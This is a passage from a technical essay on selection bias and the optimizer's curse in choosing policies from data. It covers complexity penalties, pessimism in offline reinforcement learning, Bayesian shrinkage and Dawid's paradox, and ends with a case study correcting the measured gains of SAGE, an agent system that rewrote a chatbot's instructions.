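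This works less well for rules with thresholds, where a tiny change in t can flip a decision. But we can instead count the different sets of decisions that thresholds produce on the data. If 10,000 patients all have different test results, the infinitely many possible thresholds produce only 10,001 different sets of decisions, because any two thresholds between the same two neighboring results lead to the same decisions.

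The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this idea to other classes with two actions. A policy class shatters a set of cases if its policies can produce every possible combination of decisions on them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give one patient either decision, but given two patients, they cannot diagnose the one with the lower result and clear the one with the higher.

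If the dimension is d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of different sets of decisions on m cases to (em/d)^d, for m of at least d. The logarithm of this limit, d ln(em/d), replaces ln|Π|. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, it is about 79, whereas the logarithm of all 2^10,000 possible sets of decisions is 6,931. The replacement requires an extra step because the sets of decisions depend on the same data that the analyst uses to estimate the values. The standard proof handles this by comparing the data with an imaginary second sample, which makes the constants larger.

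The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the policy class shatters. A class shatters a set if two assignments of actions disagree on every case in it and, for every subset, some policy in the class follows the first assignment on the subset and the second on the rest. With two actions, this is the same as the VC dimension. With K actions and Natarajan dimension d, the logarithm of the number of different sets of decisions the class can make on m cases is at most about d ln(mK²).

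For a finite class, the dimension is at most log₂|Π|, because shattering d cases requires at least 2^d policies. The clinic's class of 2^1000 rules reaches this limit, with a dimension of 1,000. The dimension can also be much smaller than the limit, as with a class of a million thresholds, which has a dimension of 1.

### What the constants mean in practice

Jin, Ren and colleagues derive a penalty of this type for records of past decisions. Such records are harder to use than diagnoses, because they usually show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. A common solution is to keep only the cases in which the doctor did what the policy would have done, and to weight each by 1/e, where e is the doctor's probability of making that choice. If e is 1%, each matching case counts a hundred times, and the estimate is very noisy.

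Their penalty is β·s(π), where s(π) approximates the standard error of the policy's estimate and β is a multiplier that depends on the class. If e is the same in every case, s(π) is about 1/√(me). When past decisions followed a fixed rule, they prove that the bounds hold for the whole class if β is at least

10√(2[d ln(mK²) + ln(16/δ)]).

If the people or algorithms making the past decisions learned as they went along, the observations are no longer independent, and the requirement rises to

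67 · (ln m)^(α/2) · √(d ln(mK²) + ln(16/δ)).

Here α is a number of at least 1 that depends on how rare the rarest past choices were allowed to become.

The easiest case has threshold rules (d = 1), two treatments that doctors chose equally often, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05. The standard error s(π) is then about 0.014. If past decisions followed a fixed rule, β is about 57, so the penalty is 0.81. If they adapted, β is about 820 even with α = 1, and the penalty is 11.6. The theorem limits regret to twice the penalty, but values lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1 and both limits are too large to be informative. Bringing the limit below 1 takes about 28,000 records in the first case and 14 million in the second.

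The constants are large because each step of the proof loosens the bound, and the proof has to cover infinite classes, very small values of e and, in the second case, dependent data. They do not measure how wrong the estimates are. Jin, Ren and colleagues also prove a lower limit. With a fixed past rule, every method has an expected regret of at least 0.12√(d/(me)) on some problem, which is about 0.002 in the example. The theory therefore places the worst-case regret between 0.002 and 1. It does settle how the penalty should scale, because up to logarithms the upper and lower limits both grow with the square root of the dimension and shrink with the square root of the number of records.

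Simpler settings allow much better constants. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derive a bound for a single policy that compresses large weights logarithmically, and prove it tighter than the usual bound based on the measured variance. Their bound contains the term ln(1/δ), so for a finite list of policies a union bound turns this into ln(|Π|/δ). Applied to a million policies with the same 10,000 records, their formula gives a width of about 0.12. That is a seventh of the penalty for the threshold rules, although the logarithm of the count is larger. (For infinite classes they use PAC-Bayesian bounds, which replace the count with a distance from a prior distribution over policies.)

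In their experiments, Jin, Ren and colleagues chose β by cross-validation instead of using the theorem's multiplier. They tried values between 0.1 and 15, learning a policy on one part of the data and scoring it on another. On 33 classification datasets that they converted into decision problems, this beat the greedy rule in many cases. In a simulation where the past decisions alternated between favoring the better and the worse options, a small penalty beat the greedy rule but a large one did worse. Tuning β this way makes sense for choosing a policy, but it gives up the guarantee, because a lower bound isn't known to hold with 95% confidence when its multiplier is a twentieth of what the proof requires.

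### Sequences of decisions

One decision often affects the situation for the next, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment over several visits. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the chooser sees a state, takes an action and receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for such a process from existing records alone.

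Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the penalty one step at a time. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards:

1. At the last step, estimate the reward of each action in each state, and subtract a penalty for that state and action.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. This result becomes the state's pessimistic value, after limiting it to the range that is possible with the steps that remain.
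3. Move one step back. Estimate each action's reward plus the average pessimistic value of the state that follows, subtract a penalty, and choose again.
4. Repeat until the first step.

If each penalty is at least as large as the error in the corresponding estimate, the regret is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. This is the earlier result with one comparator's penalty spread over H steps. The penalty for an action in a given state shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples of it in the records. The bound therefore depends on how often the records contain the best policy's actions in the states it would reach, and gaps elsewhere do not raise it.

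Step 3 adds a difficulty because the analyst averages the pessimistic values over the same records that produced them. If some patients did well by luck after reaching a certain state, that luck may raise the state's value, and the analyst then averages this value over the same patients. A standard inequality limits the average's error for a value function fixed in advance (one that assigns a value to every possible next state). Here the value function is the result of a search, so the limit has to hold for every value function that the method might produce.

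Jin, Yang and Wang work this out for a model in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. A value function then depends on d weights and on a d × d matrix that describes how well the records cover each combination of features. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore about d², apart from logarithmic factors. The penalty grows with the square root of this logarithm, so the multiplier is proportional to dH. The factor H appears because total rewards can be as large as H.

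They also show that the analyst can avoid the extra count by dividing the records into H parts and using a different part for each step. The next step's values then do not depend on the records over which the analyst averages them, and the multiplier falls to about √d·H. But each step has only 1/H of the records, which makes the penalty √H times larger, so splitting helps only when H is smaller than d. With 100 features, splitting reduces the penalty to about a third if there are 10 steps but roughly triples it if there are 1,000.

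A proof can also be loose in more ways when the problem is sequential. Yin and colleagues give an example from the simpler task of estimating the value of one fixed policy. A standard argument adds up the worst possible errors in the transition probabilities. Its bound is larger than the one from a more careful calculation by a factor of H, the number of steps, times the number of states. With 10 steps and 100 states, the bound is 1,000 times larger for the same estimator on the same data.

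### The penalty as a worst case

The same rule can be stated without a penalty. The analyst lists every model of the world consistent with the data, evaluates each policy under the model that is worst for it, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. The list is an ambiguity set, which Li and colleagues call a confidence set.

In the simplest case, a model is a list of true values, one for each policy. It is consistent with the data if every value is within R(π) of the estimate V(π). The lowest value of policy π among consistent models is then V(π) − R(π), which is its lower confidence bound, so the two rules make the same choice. The regret proof still holds because it requires only that no policy's worst case be better than its true value, which is guaranteed if the true model is among the consistent ones.

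This form is useful when the analyst knows something about how the policies' values are related. Li and colleagues study rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights θ. They start from the ordinary least-squares estimate θ̂ and define the set of plausible weights by

‖Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)‖_p ≤ β/2,

where the matrix Σ describes how much data there is in each direction. The choice of norm determines the set's shape. It is an ellipsoid for p = 2 and a kind of box for p = ∞. If x(π) is the average of the features under policy π, its worst-case value is its estimated value minus

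(β/2) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) x(π)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The shape of the set thus determines the formula for the penalty. For the set to contain the true weights with probability 1 − δ, β must be about d^(1/p)·√(8 ln(d/δ)/m), which includes a factor of √d for the ellipsoid. The box avoids this factor but uses the norm with q = 1, which adds up absolute values. The sum of the absolute values of d numbers is never more than √d times the square root of their sum of squares, so the box's guarantee is at least as good as the ellipsoid's. Li and colleagues prove that the box's guarantee is also at least as good as that for every other p.

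When the features indicate only which state and action occurred, the box gives each combination its own lower bound, with a penalty proportional to √(ln(SA/δ)/n), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of observations of that combination. The union bound then covers S·A combinations instead of the A^S policies built from them. For the clinic with 1,000 kinds of patient, the count falls from 2^1000 to 2,000.

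This does not always make the penalty smaller, because the worst case in a box sets every combination to its worst value at once, whereas real errors partly cancel when a policy's value averages over them. Suppose the clinic has ten cases of each kind. Separate limits for the 1,000 kinds each have a width of 0.73, so the penalty on any policy, which is their average, is also 0.73 unless a worst-case value reaches zero. The union bound over all 2^1000 policies gave 0.187. But if 9,001 of the 10,000 cases are of one kind and the other 999 kinds have one case each, the limit for the common kind has a width of only 0.024. The analyst knows almost nothing about the other kinds, but they make up a tenth of the patients and so can add at most 0.1 to the penalty. The total is then about 0.12, while the union bound over policies still gives 0.187.

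## Does the penalty change which option is chosen?

A penalty can lower every estimate without changing which one is highest. Suppose a website operator tests 100 designs on equal numbers of visitors, and visitors' spending varies by the same amount under each design. Every estimate then has the same standard error, so a lower confidence bound subtracts the same amount from each. Whether that amount is one standard error or five, the design with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound. Testing 1,000 designs would justify a larger penalty, but the penalty would still be the same for every design.

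The Hoeffding width for a finite policy class is the same for every policy scored on the same m cases. Pessimistic selection therefore picks the same policy as the greedy rule and has the same regret. The penalty only makes the forecast less likely to overstate that policy's value.

### Comparing the winner with doing nothing

The size of a penalty applied equally to all new designs matters if the operator can also keep the current design. Suppose the current design's value is known exactly and set to zero, and each new design would actually lower revenue by one standard error. The best-looking of 100 new designs still appears about 1.5 standard errors better than the current one, so the greedy rule almost always adopts a harmful design.

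Deducting 1.645 standard errors, the usual amount for a one-sided 95% bound on a single estimate, helps only in a small search. With this deduction, the operator adopts a harmful design about 34% of the time after testing 100 designs and 98% of the time after testing 1,000. The one-sided union bound deducts √(2 ln(N/δ)) standard errors for N designs. With δ = 0.05, the deduction is 3.90 standard errors for 100 designs and 4.45 for 1,000, and the operator adopts a harmful design less than once in 10,000 searches.

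The larger deduction also rejects real improvements. If one of the 1,000 designs would raise revenue by three standard errors, its estimate exceeds 4.45 standard errors only about 7% of the time. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how many of the designs are good and how much a bad one costs.

### One precise option and many noisy ones

When some estimates are more precise than others, the penalty can change the ranking. Suppose one option is worth 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, while 1,000 others are worth 0 and their estimates have standard errors of 1. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, these standard errors correspond to observing the good option 100 times and each of the others once.

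The highest of the 1,000 noisy estimates averages 3.24. Deducting 1.645 standard errors lowers it to about 1.60 and lowers the precise option from 1 to 0.84, so the chooser picks a worthless option. Deducting 4.45 standard errors instead lowers the highest noisy estimate to about −1.21 and the precise option to 0.55, so the chooser correctly picks the precise option.

| Number of noisy options | Greedy rule picks a noisy option | Fixed multiplier, 1.645 | Growing multiplier, √(2 ln(N/δ)) |
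|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

The fixed rule starts to fail at around 100 noisy options. A noisy option wins only if its estimate is above about 2.48, which is the precise option's lower bound of 0.84 plus the deduction of 1.645. Each noisy option has a 0.66% chance of this, so with 100 of them there is about a 50% chance that at least one exceeds the threshold.

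Any fixed multiplier fails once there are enough noisy options. Deducting 4.45 standard errors regardless of the count would work for 1,000 noisy options but fail about half the time with two to three million of them. The union bound is more cautious than this example requires. A multiplier of about 3.2 is enough to pick the precise option 95% of the time among 1,000 noisy ones, and about 4.8 among a million.

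A growing multiplier can also make the choice worse. If the precise option is instead worth 0 and each of the 1,000 noisy ones is worth 0.5, any noisy option is a better choice, and both the greedy rule and the fixed deduction almost always pick one. The growing multiplier picks the precise option about four times in five, losing 0.5 each time it does.

### What the worst case can settle

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study choices of this kind, where the data are fixed and the chooser cannot collect more. True values lie between 0 and 1, and each observation has sub-Gaussian error with σ = 1. Option i has m(i) observations, and the chooser picks the option with the highest value of

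V(i) + a/√m(i).

The number a is zero for the greedy rule. The pessimistic rule uses a = −β, where β = √(2 ln(N/δ)), and so picks the highest lower confidence bound. The optimistic rule uses a = +β and picks the highest upper bound. (Optimism is a standard way to explore when the chooser can learn from each choice, which is not possible here.)

Their first theorem limits how well any rule can do, including rules outside this family. Number the options from the fewest observations to the most. For some constant c, every rule has an expected regret of at least

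c · √(max(1, ln j)/m(j))

on some problem, and this holds for every j from 1 to N. If all N options have m observations, the limit is proportional to √(ln N/m). The proof makes one option, chosen at random, better than the rest by a small amount. The largest error among the others is about √(2 ln N/m), so it can easily hide a smaller advantage, even from a chooser who knows how the problem was constructed.

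A wider search can raise the regret that no rule can avoid. When the counts are equal, every rule in the family picks the same option, so changing the penalty does not reduce this regret.

The second theorem gives a matching guarantee. For any a between −β and +β, expected regret is at most

12 · √(ln(N/δ)/m_min),

where m_min is the number of observations of the least-measured option and δ is a small number that depends on N and m_min. This exceeds the lower limit by at most a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm. In the language of decision theory, the greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules are all nearly minimax optimal, meaning that their regret on the worst possible problem is close to the smallest achievable.

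The rules can still perform differently on a particular problem. In the example with one precise option, the noisy options have one observation each, so m_min is 1. The guaranteed bound on regret is then more than 12, although regret cannot exceed 1 in this setting. The theorem is therefore consistent with the fixed rule losing the full 1, as it nearly always does, and with the pessimistic rule losing 0.5 in the reversed example.

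### Which problems favor pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also derive bounds that depend on which options the data cover. Let u(i) = β/√m(i) be the full penalty for option i. Each bound below holds for every option i, up to a small added δ, so we can choose the i that makes it smallest.

| Rule | Expected regret is at most | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | regret of i + 2u(i) | one good option |
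| Greedy | regret of i + u(i) + largest u among options worse than i | one good option and everything worse |
| Optimistic | regret of i + 2 × largest u among options worse than i | everything worse than some good option |

Suppose some options are good and the rest are bad, and the data contain many observations of some options and almost none of the others. If the well-measured options include a good one but no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good option, while the optimistic rule picks a bad one with little or no data. If the data instead cover all the bad options and none of the good ones, the pessimistic rule picks a bad option and the optimistic rule picks a good one.

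The second situation is rarer if coverage is random. Xiao and colleagues consider N options with different true values, pick a random subset of size k, and give those options unlimited observations and the rest one each. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least

1 − k!(N − k)!/N!.

The subtracted term is the chance that the subset consists of exactly the k worst options. The formula gives 1/2 for two options and 99.6% for ten options, five of them well measured. The same argument applies to the comparison with the greedy rule.

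A smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller regret, so they also ran simulations. With 100 options whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when 30% of the data came from the best option or the tenth-best. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the best option, or the best ten, appeared very rarely in the data. With only two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best in half the problems. They then increased the number of options, giving a random half or quarter of them 100 observations each, and the share of problems in which pessimism was best rose quickly towards 100%.

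The random subsets affect this result because they make coverage unrelated to value. Pessimism probably helps more with doctors' records, since doctors tend to repeat treatments that work. It may help less in a search for something better than current practice, because the options with little data are the new ones, and some of them may be improvements.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that most real problems resemble the example with 1,000 worthless options. They expect a typical policy class to contain an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones, with too little data to evaluate most of them. The greedy rule will then probably pick a bad policy, because most of the overestimated ones are bad. They cite experiments in which reinforcement learning systems overestimated values and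 performed poorly. The argument would fail if most of the unfamiliar policies in a class were good.

They also analyze partial pessimism, in which the chooser deducts a fraction α of the full penalty. With high probability, regret is at most

regret of i + (1 + α)u(i) + (1 − α) × largest u of any policy.

Raising α slightly increases the term for the well-measured comparator i but reduces the last term, which comes from the worst-measured policy. In the 1-versus-1,000 example, a deduction of 1.645 is 37% of the full penalty of 4.45. The last term is then about 2.8, far more than the good option's advantage of 1. At α = 1 the last term disappears, but Buckman and colleagues note that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1.

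### Is pessimism optimal?

Jin, Yang and Wang proved that pessimistic value iteration is nearly minimax optimal for offline reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues say that their results challenge such claims. The greedy and optimistic rules are also nearly optimal in the worst case, at least in the simple setting where the chooser picks one option, so this property alone is not a reason to prefer pessimism.

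They then ask whether any rule is close to the best on every problem. A rule that always picks option 1 has no regret when option 1 is best, so they compare each rule only with others that are nearly minimax optimal. Even with this restriction, no rule is close to the best on every problem. For two options with normal errors, they construct a pair of mirror-image problems, one where option 1 is better and one where option 2 is. A rule that slightly favors option 1 does better on the first problem and worse on the second, and the greedy rule minimizes the larger of the two regrets. But on each problem, the rule that slightly favors the better option has less regret than the greedy rule, by a factor that grows without limit as observations accumulate.

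This result is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the ratio of two tiny regrets. In the construction with 100 observations of each option, the true values are one unit apart and the greedy rule's expected regret is less than a trillionth of a unit. Reducing that regret by a factor of hundreds would make no noticeable difference. The result rules out one way of proving that pessimism is best, but it gives no practical reason to avoid pessimism.

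To find a criterion that does favor pessimism, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. They define this difficulty as the smallest average error that a good estimator could achieve if the best option were already known. It is proportional to 1/√m(b), where b is the best option, so the criterion gives regret more weight when the best option has more observations.

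By this measure, the pessimistic rule's ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations, though the constant may contain a logarithm of N. The ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. The proof uses two options whose true values differ by 0.1. The worse option has a single observation, while the better one has more and more. Because the worse option's single observation is often high, the greedy rule's regret never falls below about 0.046, even as the difficulty of estimating the best option's value falls towards zero.

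This criterion justifies pessimism for someone who wants to do well whenever the data cover the best option, but people have little reason to adopt it if they expect the best option to be poorly measured.

In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) studies regret averaged over problems whose true values come from a known prior distribution. He proves that picking the action with the highest expected reward given the data has the lowest average regret of any rule, including pessimistic ones. He calls this rule greedy, but it differs from picking the highest raw estimate because the prior has already moved estimates based on little data toward the prior mean.

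### When the search cannot find the best-scoring policy

All of these results assume that the chooser can find the option with the highest penalized estimate. With 1,000 options, this only requires sorting them. But a policy that chooses among a million products has parameters that are tuned by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method that may stop far from the best setting. Aouali and Sakhi (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* that this difficulty can matter more than the accuracy of the estimates.

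Aouali tests the idea on recommendation data with 60,000 films, 200,000 Twitch items and a million books. The policy recommends an item based on half of a user's history and earns a reward of 1 if the item is in the other half. The training records come from an older policy that recommended only its top 100 items for each user.

The usual method estimates a new policy's value by weighting each recorded reward by π/e, where π is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action and e is the old policy's. This estimate can be nearly flat over large regions of the new policy's parameter space. If only one of K actions earns a reward and the new policy starts with equal probabilities, the rewarded action has probability 1/K and the slope is at most about √2/K. Aouali proves that on some problems gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best achievable value of 1 for a number of steps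 proportional to K.

A simpler method, which he calls clipped local policy improvement, replaces π with its logarithm and maximizes the average of

R · ln π / max(e, τ),

where R is the reward and τ is a small number that limits the weights. This is a poor estimate of a policy's value, but for a common type of policy it is concave, so it has no false peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. It produced better policies than the estimation-based methods on all three datasets.

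Aouali then added pessimism to the estimation-based methods. He tried four versions, including the logarithmic smoothing of Sakhi and colleagues, over a range of penalty weights. None outperformed the simpler method at any weight. He explains this using a typical penalty, which grows with the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the old policy's. A small penalty leaves the plateaus and false peaks in place, but one large enough to remove them keeps the new policy so close to the old one that it misses most of the possible improvements.

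The size of the action space seems to matter. When Aouali reduced the film data to 500 items or fewer, an estimation-based method without a penalty learned faster at first than the simpler method, which still ended with a better policy. This fits his explanation, because with fewer actions each one starts with a higher probability and the plateaus are shorter.

Aouali varied the penalty's weight directly instead of deriving it from the number of candidates, so the experiment does not test whether a penalty should grow with that number. The simpler method also includes some pessimism, because it discounts the actions about which the records contain the least information. With unlimited data, it would give each action a probability proportional to its average reward times e/max(e, τ), where e is the probability that the old policy took the action. This factor is 1 when e is at least τ and smaller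 for rarer actions.

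## Does a Bayesian need to count the candidates?

The confidence penalties for a finite class all contain the number of candidates, but a Bayesian can leave it out. Bayesians revise each estimate using a prior distribution, which describes how likely different true values were before anyone measured them, and choose by the revised estimates. If the prior and the description of the noise are right, the chosen candidate's revised estimate is correct on average, however many candidates there were.

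### Why the selection drops out

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse and called it "disciplined skepticism". The analyst states a prior for the true values μ and a distribution for the estimates V given those values. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution of the true values given the estimates. The analyst replaces each V(i) with the posterior mean, v(i) = E[μ(i) | V], and picks the candidate w with the highest posterior mean.

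The proof is short. Once the estimates are known, w is one particular candidate, so

E[μ(w) − v(w) | V] = E[μ(w) | V] − v(w) = 0.

This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it also holds on average over them. It doesn't depend on N or require the candidates to be independent. It would also hold for someone who always picked the third-highest candidate.

Ordinary unbiased estimates lack this property. They average out to the truth if we hold the true values fixed and repeat the measurements, but w changes with the noise in those repetitions. Smith and Winkler call the issue "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under Luke Muehlhauser's article *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The chooser knows the estimates but not the true values when making the choice, so the analyst should hold the estimates fixed.

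If the true values are normal with mean M and variance s², and the noise is normal with variance e², the posterior mean is

v(i) = M + b·[V(i) − M], where b = s²/(s² + e²).

This adjustment is called shrinkage. In titotal's charity example, b is 0.8, so we should expect an intervention that appears to save 200 more lives than average to save 160 more.

The formula does not contain N, but the deduction still grows with the search. The deduction is a fraction 1 − b of the winner's measured lead, so on average it equals the expected overstatement in this model, κ(N)·e²/√(s² + e²), where κ(N) is again the expected maximum of N standard normal errors. With s = e = 1, a Bayesian deducts an average of 1.77 from the best of 100 candidates and 3.44 from the best of a million. The analyst does not need to enter the number of candidates, because a wider search produces a higher winning estimate and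 the formula deducts more from a higher estimate.

### Dawid's paradox

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusions about a treatment are the same whether the analyst chose it in advance or because its result was the highest. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Frequentists judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions of an experiment, and if the experiment includes picking the best of ten treatments, they expect the analysis to allow for that. Dawid saw nothing illogical in the Bayesian result, but suggested that anyone who disliked it should closely examine the kind of prior that makes it possible.

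Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with drugs in early laboratory tests. He simulated groups of ten drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1, measured with a noise variance of 4, so b is 0.2. He took one drug at random from each of 500 groups, and the drug with the highest measurement from each of another 500. The top-ranked drugs had higher measurements and higher true effects, but the line relating true effect to measurement had almost the same slope, 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top-ranked ones. A drug that measured 3 had the same expected effect whether it was chosen at random or for ranking first.

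Senn argues that someone who can write down the prior already knows the distribution of effects across the whole population of drugs. The other nine drugs are a random sample from that population, so their results add no information about the tenth. This is a lot to claim to know. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), Senn remarks that drawing such a distribution from data would take dozens of true drug effects, if not hundreds or thousands. A prior can be vague about one drug and still be, in his phrase, "infinitely informative" about itself.

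A hierarchical model assumes less of that certainty by putting a prior on the mean of the prior. Senn supposes that the ten drugs belong to one chemical class. The average effect of the class, φ, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 − γ², and each drug's true effect is normal around φ with variance γ². The prior for any single drug is unchanged, since the variances still add up to 1. But each drug's result is now evidence about φ, and therefore about the other drugs.

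In Senn's numerical example, the noise variance is 1/2, the top drug measures 3 and the rest average 1. Without the hierarchy, the top drug's posterior mean is 2. With the hierarchy and 99 other drugs, it falls to 1.67 if γ² is 0.25 and rises to 2.19 if γ² is 0.75. If γ² is 0.5, it stays at 2 however many drugs there are. The other drugs did better than the prior mean of 0, which raises the estimate for the whole class. But the more alike the drugs in a class are (the smaller γ² is), the less plausible it is that one of them far exceeds the rest, which lowers the estimate for the top drug.

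More drugs matter in this model because they make the estimate of the class average more precise. The formula is the same for any drug with a given measurement, so rank adds information only when the other results are hidden. Senn's simulation of the hierarchical case related each drug's true effect to its own measurement alone. The lines for random and top-ranked drugs separated because coming first out of ten gives information about the other nine. An analyst with all ten results has already used that information, but someone who hears only about the winner needs to ask how many candidates there were. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) describes the hierarchical model as a way to partially restore the frequentist intuition.

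### Learning the prior from the candidates

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. The candidates' estimates have variance s² + e², so an analyst who knows the noise variance e² can subtract it from the observed variance to estimate the prior variance s². If s and e are both 1, the standard error of the result is about 0.94 with 10 candidates and 0.09 with 1,000. A wider search increases the winner's overstatement but also lets the analyst estimate the necessary deduction more precisely.

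A commenter on Muehlhauser's article describes a puzzle that shows the method at work. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One carries an exact label of 50. Each of the others carries the number of coins inside plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and these labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The obvious choice is the box marked 60. But the dice alone give the labels a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so hardly any of the variation can be real. With s² at 5, b is 0.07, and the box marked 60 shrinks to about 49.4, just below the exact 50. All nine noisy boxes in fact held 45 coins. The commenter calls this a correction for multiple comparisons, yet the calculation never asks how many boxes the 60 had beaten. (Nine labels are a thin basis for a prior, and had the boxes really varied as much as the dice, 60 would have been the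 right pick.)

Companies that run many online experiments have the data to do this properly. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) develops empirical Bayes estimators for experiments with many versions of a product. These had lower average squared error than the usual differences in means, and their confidence intervals remained accurate under most reasonable conditions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports tests of a newer method at Meta, where it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

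### Moving the estimates or widening the intervals

The classical response to many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which applies the union bound to a set of tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a correction should change the estimates, whereas Bonferroni leaves them unchanged and widens the intervals around them. A hierarchical model moves the estimates towards each other, the noisiest ones furthest.

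Their main example is a program of home visits and child care for premature and low-birth-weight infants, which ran at eight sites. The program had a statistically significant effect on test scores at seven sites with ordinary 95% intervals, but at only five with Bonferroni intervals. Gelman and his coauthors object that the correction guards against finding an effect where the true effect is exactly zero, which they rarely believe possible in social policy. They worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. Estimates are often large because of noise, and widening the interval around an inflated estimate doesn't reduce the estimate itself.

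They concede that building the comparisons into a model "puts more of a burden on the model". They also say that methods that control the share of false findings may suit genetics, where researchers test thousands of effects and many may be close to zero.

### Tweedie's formula

The shrinkage formula assumes that the true values follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption and keeps only the normal noise. Let f(y) be the density of the estimates, meaning the height at y of a smooth histogram of all of them. Then

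E[μ | V = y] = y + e² · f′(y)/f(y).

The formula follows from the slope of the normal density. For a given μ, the slope of an estimate's density at y is (μ − y)/e² times the density. Averaging over the prior gives f′(y) = f(y) · (E[μ | V = y] − y)/e², which rearranges to the formula. Instead of the prior, the analyst needs only the distribution of the estimates, which can be observed.

The histogram f falls above its peak, so f′ is negative there and the formula lowers high estimates. In this region, more candidates lie just below y than just above it, so a candidate measured at y is more likely to have a true value below y than above it. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, credit Bradley Efron with showing in 2011 that this is the right correction for an estimate that someone inspects because it is extreme.

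The slope is hard to judge at the winner, which sits at the edge of the histogram with few other estimates nearby. The shape of the tail matters a lot there. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the highest estimate is 7. If the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is 3.5. If they follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, it is about 5.6, because with an exponential tail the deduction stops growing as the estimate rises. Ten or twenty candidates are too few to show which distribution is right.

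### Eight rounds of improving a chatbot

Zhu and colleagues used the normal version to correct their own results from SAGE, a system of AI agents that rewrites a language model's instructions. They ran SAGE for eight cycles on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, SAGE studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions, and the company tested one to three versions on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. The company then adopted the version with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, if it had passed safety checks. In one cycle, no version beat the existing instructions.

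Multiplying the measured gains of the seven winners together gives an improvement of 29.4%. To correct this, Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to all 19 versions they had tested, including the losers. The average gain was 1.02%, the true gains had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, and the average standard error was 3.05%. With more noise than real variation, the shrinkage was heavy:

| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | b | Adjusted gain |
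|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |

The adjusted gains multiply to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

They also estimated the overstatement by simulation. For each cycle they drew as many true gains from the fitted prior as there had been versions, added noise, picked the highest result and recorded how far it exceeded the truth. Subtracting these averages left a total gain of 11.1%. The simulation counts the candidates and the shrinkage formula does not, yet the two answers are close, as the theory predicts. (Gelman, Rogard and Lu had compared the same pair of remedies, simulation from a fitted model and hierarchical Bayes, in their 2007 paper on decision trees.)

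Both calculations use the same prior, so their agreement doesn't test it. Nineteen noisy results give only a rough estimate of how much the true gains vary. The estimated variance is about 3.5, with a standard error of roughly 4. The total would be about 7% if every version had the same true gain of 1.02%, and about 20% if the standard deviation of the true gains were twice the estimate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the fitted prior as known.

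### When the prior is wrong

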